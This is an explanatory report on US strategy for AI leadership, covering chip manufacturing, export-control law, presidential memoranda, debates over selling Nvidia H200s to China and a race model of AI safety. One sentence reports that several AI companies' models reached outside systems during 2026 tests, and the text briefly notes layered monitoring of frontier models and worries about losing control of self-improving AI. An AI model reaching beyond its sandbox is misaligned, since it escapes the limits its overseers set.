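# US national-security strategy for AI leadership: chips, talent, energy and allied access to frontier AI

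## How AI chips are made and how US export law reaches them

The United States treats leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) as a national-security goal, which both the Biden and second Trump administrations have pursued in four ways. They have restricted exports of AI chips and the machines that make them, set policy on foreign scientists and engineers, tried to speed up the building of data centres and power plants, and decided the terms on which other countries may have American chips and models. The export controls are the most elaborate of these policies. To understand them, readers need to know how AI chips are made and how US law can apply to chips that never enter the United States.

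### Why frontier AI needs so many chips

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers run huge quantities of text and other data through the model in batches and adjust the weights a little after each one. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate that training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data.

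As an illustration, training a model that uses 100 billion weights on each token, on 20 trillion tokens, takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁵. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip prominent in US policy, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and in practice reaches perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, one H200 would need about 950 years to train the model, and 10,000 connected H200s would need about five weeks. Running the finished model for users takes additional chips.

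This processing capacity, called compute, is easier for a government to control than algorithms or data, which can cross a border in seconds. Chips have to be physically shipped, and only a handful of companies can make good ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, justified controlling them by arguing that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It added that China seeks the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. By November 2026, the dangers BIS listed in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also included cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft and disinformation.

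### From design to data centre

Nvidia produces the design files for the H200 in California but owns no chip factories. It earns more from AI chips than all its rivals combined. AMD, also Californian, is its closest competitor in the open market, while Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. All these companies lay out billions of transistors with specialised software, most of which comes from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and the US-based software arm of Germany's Siemens.

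The files go to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC took about 70% of the world's foundry revenue in 2025. Its share of advanced AI chips is higher, because it makes nearly all of Nvidia's and AMD's. It has a plant in Arizona, but most of its advanced production is in Taiwan.

Fabrication builds the circuit up in layers on a silicon wafer, over hundreds of steps and several months. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it with light and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. The printing step, called lithography, limits how small the features can be. TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet light for the finest layers, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells the machines for this. Nikon and Canon of Japan still compete with ASML in older types of lithography. The machines for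 the other steps come largely from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Every advanced plant needs some American equipment, and much of US export law depends on this.

A processor this fast would spend most of its time waiting for data from ordinary memory, so chipmakers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. Each stack consists of thin memory chips piled on top of one another and joined by vertical wires. The H200 has six stacks, which together deliver about 4.8 trillion bytes a second. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all of the world's HBM. SK Hynix had more than half of the market in 2025.

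TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a slab of silicon that connects them. This step, called advanced packaging, has at times limited the supply of AI chips more than fabrication has. Other firms, many of them Taiwanese, build the packaged chips into servers, commonly eight to a machine, and ship the servers to a data centre. There, fast networks join thousands of chips into one computer.

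The United States thus dominates chip design, design software and several kinds of chipmaking machine. Its partners supply the rest, with lithography machines coming from the Netherlands, fabrication and packaging from Taiwan, and most memory from South Korea. Washington can restrict supply at several points, but it does not control the whole supply chain, and an H200 can go from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Asia without entering the United States.

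### What the law covers

The controls are authorised by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of that year's defence authorisation act. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cites the act for the power to keep a list of controlled items, require licences and prohibit unauthorised shipments. BIS uses these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

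The Act also lets BIS change the rules without first publishing a proposal and waiting for comments. BIS has done this for nearly every chip control, usually by issuing an "interim final rule" that takes effect immediately and invites comments afterwards. After the first round in 2022, companies complained that the rules were too complex for all but a few specialists and that BIS should have consulted them earlier. BIS replied in 2023 that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and parts. The stockpiling argument is convincing, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about complexity, which BIS partly conceded by simplifying the chip definitions.

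The Bureau of Industry and Security regulates exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within a single foreign country. Goods that pass through one country on the way to another count as going to the final destination, so a chip shipped from the United States through Singapore to China is an export to China. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as a "deemed" export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence.

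The EAR long did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a 2009 BIS advisory opinion. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore use the same chip over a network in a Malaysian data centre. In November 2026 BIS narrowed this gap by requiring a licence for chips for data centres that provide large amounts of compute to such companies.

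### How an exporter finds out whether it needs a licence

The exporter first classifies the item. Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a code, the export control classification number. In 3A090, the code for AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for hardware. Other letters are B for production equipment, D for software and E for technology, which covers know-how such as blueprints. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends largely on a speed score called total processing performance (TPP). HBM is covered by paragraph 3A090.c, and computers that contain AI chips fall under 4A090. Products that perform like AI chips but belong elsewhere on the list, for example because they contain encryption, carry a ".z" after their number. Commercial goods that no entry describes are labelled EAR99 and seldom need a licence.

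The rules also depend on the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* sorts countries into groups, and a country can belong to several. Partners in groups A:5 and A:6 get easier terms. The D groups cover countries that raise concerns about national security (D:1), nuclear matters (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missile technology (D:4). D:5, which matters most for AI chips, contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Venezuela. The State Department decides which countries are embargoed, and its list prevails if it differs from D:5. Hong Kong counts as part of China, but Macau is not in D:5, which is why many rules apply to "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5".

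US export rules for AI chips depend on the buyer's nationality as well as its location. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, has needed a licence wherever it operates. BIS later moved this requirement into a Biden-era rule. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in 2025, some exporters doubted that the requirement still applied. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that it did.

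The exporter must also check the parties to the transaction and how the item will be used. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people who need a licence for items that others may buy freely. BIS can add to it quickly. In December 2024 it added 140 names in a single rule (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). Separate end-use rules require a licence when the exporter knows that an item will go into, for example, a Chinese supercomputer. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking.

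If the answers point to a licence requirement, the exporter looks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission for defined cases. One exception, which BIS created in 2023, covered certain chips if the exporter notified BIS. If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a licence, and BIS and other agencies judge the application by a published policy. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a problem, and under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Case-by-case review falls between the two. The policy often matters more than the licence requirement, since few companies will build a business on applications they expect to be refused.

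### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule extends the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to some goods made outside the United States, including chips made in Taiwan. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item can come under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software. It can also qualify if it comes from a plant in which a "major component", meaning any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, is itself the direct product of such technology. Because every advanced plant relies heavily on American machinery, this second condition covers practically every advanced chip in the world.

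The rule then narrows its coverage by product, destination or user. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out twelve versions, including ones for Russia, Iran, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Four apply to companies and other bodies whose Entity List entries carry particular footnotes. The version for footnote 1, which the bureau devised for the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei, covers any product of the specified American technology, however ordinary.

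The version for AI chips covers items under 3A090, 4A090 and the ".z" entries. In 2024 it applied only to shipments to certain country groups and to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. It now applies to shipments to "any location worldwide". That wording comes from the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing of AI chips. BIS formally repealed most of that rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide reach. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls that choice a major development.

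A chip can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. For example, an H200 shipped from Taiwan to a Japanese company for its own use is subject to the EAR but ordinarily needs no licence. Because the EAR apply worldwide, the chip stays under US jurisdiction after delivery, and if the Japanese company later resells it to China, that sale is a reexport.

### A chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer

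Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai orders a thousand H200s, and Nvidia plans to ship them directly from Taiwan. The chips fall under 3A090 and are American designs made with American tools, so the AI-chip version of the direct product rule applies. The shipment needs a licence because China is in Country Group D:5. Because the chips would ship from outside the United States, the licence application would face a presumption of denial.

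The shipping route can change how the US reviews an export. Under the January 2026 revision, the same chips get case-by-case review if they ship to China from the United States, after an independent American laboratory has tested them in the United States and Nvidia has certified that a list of other conditions is met. To get this more favorable review, Nvidia would have to fly the chips across the Pacific to the United States and then back.

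Whoever controls the shipment must apply for the license. For an export from the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 748.4 Basic guidance related to applying for a license* requires the applicant to be the exporter, a person in the United States with authority over the shipment, which here is Nvidia. For the direct shipment from Taiwan, the applicant would be Nvidia or whichever subsidiary or distributor controls the reexport. TSMC need not apply because it has only delivered the chips to its own customer.

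If the Shanghai company designed the chip itself and hired TSMC to make it, TSMC would be the one sending a chip to China. The direct product rule covers the chip because TSMC's plant uses American equipment, and it can also cover the design files if the Chinese engineers used American software. TSMC must also presume that an advanced logic chip is a data-centre AI chip under 3A090, however the customer describes it. It needs a licence unless it can overcome that presumption in one of the ways the rules allow. Ordering through a subsidiary in Malaysia would not help the Shanghai company, because the headquarters test also applies to the parent company.

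### The main rules, October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduces controls on AI chips, supercomputers and advanced chipmaking.
- 25 October 2023: BIS publishes two rules that revise the chip and equipment controls and extend them to more countries.
- 2 December 2024: BIS issues controls on HBM, more equipment controls and new direct product rules.
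- 15 January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with compliance due from 15 May.
- 16 January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets checks for foundries and packagers.
- 13 May 2025: The Commerce Department announces that it plans to rescind and replace the AI Diffusion Rule.
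- 29 September 2025: The Affiliates Rule extends Entity List licensing to affiliates of listed companies.
- 10 November 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspends the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026, unless extended.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves H200-class exports from the United States to China to case-by-case review.
- July 2026: A rule in the Federal Register (2026) gives the United Arab Emirates more favourable export status.
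- 19 November 2026: BIS restricts remote access, adds licence requirements for five countries and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

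## Setting the goal: what the United States means by AI leadership

US presidents and their officials use "AI leadership" to mean four things: having the most capable models, keeping China from building comparable ones, getting the rest of the world to use American AI products, and putting AI to work in the US armed forces and intelligence agencies. These aims often support one another, but they conflict when officials decide whether to sell chips to China.

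### How AI became a security goal

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, in the defence act that also contains the export-control law. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners said the United States was unprepared for competition in AI and that China might overtake it within a decade. They recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced microelectronics, keeping the best chipmaking machines out of Chinese factories, admitting more skilled immigrants, and making the armed forces "AI-ready" by 2025. Later presidents kept most of these aims but dropped the numbers and dates.

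Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, abandoned the goal of a fixed gap on 16 September 2022. He told a conference held by Schmidt's new think tank that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Under the old goal, the United States could sell China older chips whenever American chips improved, but the new goal gave it a reason to refuse any sale that helped China, however old the chip.

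BIS issued the first controls on AI chips three weeks later. The official reason was the danger of Chinese weapons programmes. Some allies found this too weak to justify reversing 25 years of trade policy, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The larger reason was the strategic importance of frontier AI, which the administration mostly did not discuss in public until Biden signed a memorandum on the subject two years later.

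### What the official texts order

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25; Biden, 2024), dated 24 October 2024, set three objectives: to lead the development of safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security with safeguards, and to build an international framework for governing it. Biden told agencies to bring foreign AI experts to the country faster and the White House chief of staff to coordinate quicker permits for data centres and power lines. Intelligence agencies had to list the ways foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute became AI companies' main contact for voluntary tests of frontier models before release. The memorandum contained no new chip controls and, as CSIS noted, never mentioned China by name.

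Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but left NSM-25 in force for another sixteen months. His own programme, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, followed in July 2025. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) quotes the plan's premise that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Most of the plan's more than 90 recommended actions take effect only when the president or an agency acts on them. Trump signed three executive orders on the day of its release, including one to speed up permits for data centres and one to set up a programme for exporting American AI.

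The plan recommends offering the whole American AI stack, from chips to applications, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It also recommends denying advanced compute to adversaries, with tighter enforcement and new controls on components of chipmaking machines. Sorting countries into partners and adversaries can reconcile the two recommendations, but the plan does not settle what to do when an adversary wants to buy a slightly outdated product.

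The National Security Strategy, which the White House published in early December 2025, is no more definite. Such strategies state a president's priorities and seldom contain instructions with deadlines. Trump said he wanted American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to "drive the world forward", and he described technological preeminence as the surest long-term way to prevent a major war in Asia. Within days he announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. An official could cite the strategy to defend that decision as a way to spread American technology, or to oppose it as a threat to preeminence.

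Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. Its successor, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), refers to securing "a decisive and enduring AI advantage", but almost all its orders concern the government's own use of AI. They fall under four pillars called adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The military and intelligence agencies had 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could quickly obtain the best models from several companies. They had 90 days to plan secure computing facilities and an AI testing range, and to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Other orders cover a reserve of outside experts, and help for companies against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

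The strictest provisions concern contractors. Agencies must make sure no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that US forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, although agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. These provisions follow a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

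NSPM-11 contains no orders on visas, permits for private data centres or chip exports. Trump handles permits and exports through other orders and BIS rules. The repeal of NSM-25 left a gap on foreign talent, because NSM-25 had declared the entry of highly skilled AI workers a national-security priority, and the only talent measures in NSPM-11 are on hiring and training for the government.

Analysts disagree about how much Trump's memorandum changed Biden's policy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the civil-liberties language as lip service. But in their essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, former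 officials Nguyen and Horowitz both treat safeguards as a real part of the policy. Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under Biden, sees more continuity than change. The Biden and Trump texts support him on one principle, since both hold commanders responsible for what their AI systems do. They differ more on who checks the models: Biden gave the leading role to a civilian standards body and wanted shared international norms, whereas Trump's memorandum leaves testing to defence and intelligence agencies and their contracts.

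The documents of 29 September 2026 add little to the definition of the goal. Executive Order 14434 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI". The legal definition stays the same until Congress changes it, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has to draft a proposal (the law firm Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). Ten weeks later, some agencies were still using the old term (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

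On the same day, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted four layers of control over frontier models: internal monitoring, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026), but he did not define what leading the world means.

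### Where the two administrations agree and differ

Biden and Trump both assumed that private companies would build frontier AI and that the government's job was to help them get electricity and computing capacity, protect them from foreign spies, and buy their products faster. Both regarded China as the main rival and used export controls against it.

The Biden and Trump administrations differed on what the lead is for. Biden wrote that success would depend on American technology and on American leadership in "developing effective global norms". In a speech to the UN Security Council in September 2026, Kratsios argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation, according to Wiley's alert. Biden's officials treated foreign experts as a source of strength, but Trump's main AI texts do not. Biden's last major export rule would have rationed chips across most of the world,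 while Trump's officials count each foreign data centre full of American chips as a success. The two administrations differed most over China. Biden's officials tightened the limits on chip sales to China three times, and Trump allowed licensed sales of a chip that those limits had blocked.

### Four goals and one chip sale

Suppose a Chinese cloud company with no known military ties wants to buy 100,000 H200s. The H200 is now a mid-range Nvidia chip, behind the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations. Whether the sale serves American leadership depends on which of the four goals the official has in mind.

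An official who wants the largest lead in capability would first ask whether chips are scarce, because every H200 uses memory and factory time that could go into a chip for an American laboratory. If American buyers are waiting, selling H200s to China slows them down and speeds up a Chinese competitor. If factories have spare capacity, the revenue can pay for the next design, and the official has to weigh that gain against the help to China. The sale would just meet the commission's old two-generation rule, applied to AI chips, but would probably fail Sullivan's standard.

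Someone whose aim is denial would refuse the sale and would care little that Nvidia has a better chip than the H200. The relevant comparison is with the chips the Chinese company could otherwise get. If the H200 is much better than Chinese chips, or if those chips are in short supply, the sale gives China computing power it would not have had.

An official who wants the world to run on American AI would naturally favor selling Nvidia chips to a Chinese company, because its engineers would keep writing software for them. The official might oppose the sale if the company planned to use the chips to offer cheap AI services in Brazil or Indonesia, because American cloud and model companies would lose customers there.

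The sale has the least bearing on military adoption. A Pentagon official trying to get models onto classified networks has no reason to object unless the order takes chips that the government's own data centres need. The official would worry about the Chinese military using the chips, but that concern belongs to the separate goal of denying China chips. American forces could have all the AI they want and still face a better-equipped opponent, or the United States could keep chips from China while its own forces fail to use theirs.

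An official who wants all four can attach conditions to the sale, such as a volume cap, priority for American customers and a ban on military use. BIS did roughly this in January 2026. Conditions reduce the conflict but don't remove it, because the chips that keep a Chinese developer buying from Nvidia also train its models.

### Whether sales keep China dependent

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should withhold its best chips but sell China enough that its developers became addicted to American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that export controls give the Chinese market to Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. Developers write programs for Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, and moving them to another chip takes time and money. The argument for selling is that as long as developers stay with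 Nvidia, Huawei earns less, gets less feedback from customers and improves more slowly.

This works only if American chips replace Chinese ones. Suppose Chinese factories can make 100,000 chips a year of roughly H200 quality, and Nvidia is allowed to sell 80,000 more. If Chinese companies want 250,000, they buy everything available, so the country's supply rises from 100,000 to 180,000 and Huawei loses no sales. If they want only 150,000 and prefer Nvidia, they buy its 80,000 and another 70,000 at home. Huawei and its domestic rivals then lose 30,000 sales, though China still ends up with 50,000 more chips than before. The further China's own supply falls short of demand, the more American sales help Chinese AI and the less they help the American stack. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, named a shortage of chips among the obstacles to AI development, which suggests that China was then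 closer to the first case, in which Huawei loses no sales.

Beijing can also refuse to become dependent. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials found Lutnick's remark insulting and discouraged companies from buying the H20, the weaker Nvidia chip he was talking about. Dependence is a weak basis for policy because the Chinese government can end it when domestic chips are good enough. Supporters of chip sales can fairly reply that Chinese engineers still prefer Nvidia, and that China gives something up for self-reliance if its government has to hold companies back. But the United States could exploit the dependence only by threatening to cut off supply, and each threat gives Chinese buyers another reason to switch. Even after a cutoff, chips already delivered would keep working for years.

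### Whether denial speeds up Chinese self-reliance

Huang said in May 2025 that the export controls had failed, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. The day after BIS issued the first controls in October 2022, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls to keep its technological hegemony and said the policy would backfire. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should pursue self-reliance in AI and mobilise the whole nation's resources for it.

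China's government had chosen self-reliance in chips long before the export controls. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 plan a year later, when China could still buy almost any chip it wanted. But Chinese cloud providers had little commercial reason to accept worse domestic chips until the controls forced them to. Their orders then gave Huawei money and experience.

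Defenders of the controls have a better answer when they point to chipmaking machines. A factory cannot meet demand for advanced chips if it cannot buy the equipment to make them, so controls on machines can limit the industry that controls on chips encourage. Denial is therefore most likely to backfire when a government blocks the chips but not the machines. In the meantime, a shortage can hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Denial may well slow Chinese developers for some years and strengthen Chinese chipmakers over a longer period. Which effect matters more depends on how soon one expects AI to become decisive.

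### Whether a lead buys safety and bargaining power

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in a 2024 essay that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain and limiting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition could then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support, until its adversaries had more to gain by joining than by competing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that a long lead would also help with safety, because a lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would let a country stop for some months to fix a dangerous model.

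A government that leads in AI may never choose to give up part of its lead to be more cautious. In May 2026 Trump postponed signing an order on oversight of advanced AI because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead (O'Brien, 2026). Less than two weeks later he signed a version that allows for some caution. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, but participation is voluntary.

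A national lead also does not give any one American company extra time, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete with each other. A company a month ahead of its nearest American rival has only that month to spare. Several of them disclosed in 2026 that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Amodei signed it and called it only "a start". His argument depends on the government being able to make all the leading companies slow down together, and the accord does not give it that power.

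The evidence for bargaining power is better, although officials have used that power for other purposes. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets. Lutnick linked the return of H20 sales to a deal on those magnets, and that November BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule as part of a truce in which China suspended some of its own controls. Chips clearly have value in a negotiation, but so do rare earths. The United States used its advantage to obtain minerals and got no Chinese commitment on AI safety.

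### Whether racing makes accidents and conflict more likely

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of the danger of an AI race. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

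If one team leads by a known amount Δ, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. It will do this only if it values a risky victory more than letting the leader win, which means *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/*e* without giving the other team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, that limit is 0.5, an even chance of disaster. If the lead doubles to 0.4, the leader can choose complete safety. If enmity also doubles, the limit falls back to 0.5.

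The model supports both Amodei and his critics. A lead makes the winner safer, but trying to win it can cancel out the benefit if it makes rivals more hostile. This result depends on strong assumptions, especially that both sides know who is ahead and that a disaster would be equally bad for everyone.

Schmidt, who had chaired the 2021 commission, warned about such hostility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They argued that a state close to dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its projects, by cyberattack or even by striking data centres. They still supported keeping chips from adversaries, so they opposed an open bid for dominance but not every kind of lead. Wang has since gone further, warning in remarks quoted by Giella that humanity could hardly keep control of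 AI that improved itself without limits.

*From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that NSPM-11 creates a military risk. It says that faster American use of AI in war and intelligence will push other countries to catch up, and that militaries with AI could misread a local clash as a strategic signal. Rivals know little about each other's systems and have no established channel for reporting accidents. The paper also predicts that the United States will give frontier AI to trusted partners and exclude others, dividing the world into blocs. Three days after the release of the AI Action Plan, Li Qiang similarly warned that AI could become the exclusive game of a few countries and companies.

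JD Vance, Trump's vice-president, has given the standard answer that China might not stop if the United States paused. China's policy lends this some support. The government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its 2019 defence white paper described a move towards "intelligent" warfare, so the Fudan scholars are wrong if they mean that Washington alone sets the pace. Vance's argument counts against stopping alone, but it does not rule out agreements. In a companion to NSM-25, Biden's advisers prohibited removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should control such decisions. They did so while the chip controls were in force, which suggests that rivals can agree on narrow rules while they compete. Neither government has yet accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI.

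### How to judge whether each goal is met

No presidential text since 2022 gives a number for judging whether the United States leads in AI. NSPM-11 comes closest for military adoption, since it orders agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national-security staff. Trump's advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan proposed in 2025 that worldwide use be measured by market share, and Krishnan suggested counting the tokens that American models produce on American hardware. The thresholds in the table are examples of what an administration could adopt.

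| Goal | What to measure | When the goal would be met | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in capability | Months between an American model's result on a hard test and the first Chinese model to match it | For example, a gap of at least 12 months on several tests, two years running | Old tests become too easy, and companies keep their best models private |
| Denial to China | Compute available to Chinese developers, including smuggled and rented chips | Supply stays well below what they would otherwise have bought, and their projects are late as a result | Nobody can observe what China would have had without controls |
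| Worldwide use of the American stack | Share of AI use outside the United States and China that runs on American chips and models, counted separately | For example, more than two-thirds in both | A Chinese model running on Nvidia chips is a success for one layer and a failure for another |
| Military adoption | Time from a model's public release to its approved use on classified networks, and results in realistic tests | Delay of weeks, with better or faster decisions than units without AI | Counting users or contracts shows activity, not military benefit |

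An administration can do well on one goal and badly on another. Large H200 sales to China would raise Nvidia's revenue but also increase China's compute, and officials who report only the revenue would appear to be succeeding. The fairest test is for officials to choose the measure before they make the decision and to state how much loss on the other three goals they would accept.

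## Deciding which chips China may buy

BIS decides which AI chips need a licence by setting limits on how fast they compute and move data. An exporter can check a chip's published specifications against these limits, but a chipmaker can just as easily design a product that falls slightly below them, as Nvidia did after the rules of October 2022 and October 2023. A chip below the limits set in January 2026 still needs a licence for China, but BIS reviews the application case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse.

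### What the rules measure

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers count this as two operations, so multiplying the speed on the data sheet by the bit length gives the TPP. A chip that handles 16-bit numbers at 1,000 trillion operations a second usually handles 8-bit numbers at 2,000 trillion, and both give a TPP of 16,000. If the formats give different scores, the highest one counts. The exporter must use the speed for "dense" data, which is half the figure Nvidia advertises for data with many zeros.

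Performance density is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop companies from splitting one fast processor into several small ones. Four processors with a TPP of 4,000 each would each fall under a limit of 4,800, though together they would be faster than an H100. But if each measured 200 square millimetres, its density would be 20, far above what the rules allow.

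Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Thousands of chips share the work of training a large model and must combine their results after each step, so slow connections leave fast chips idle. A limit on interconnect speed is meant to restrict chips suited to large clusters without restricting those that work alone, such as gaming graphics cards.

Memory bandwidth matters most for running a finished model. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each fills 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 57 tokens a second for one user. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, which limits it to about 48, though its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times as high.

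### Eight chips against three sets of limits

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence for chips with both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. In 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect criterion and required a licence for chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covered less dense chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

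The January 2026 rule kept those requirements and limited case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The table applies all three sets of limits to Nvidia's and AMD's published specifications, including those of chips released after the earlier rules.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2022 | October 2023 | January 2026 limits |
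|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | Licence | Licence | Below both |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | No licence | Licence | Below both |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence | Licence | Below both |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence | Licence | Below both |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence | No licence | Below both |
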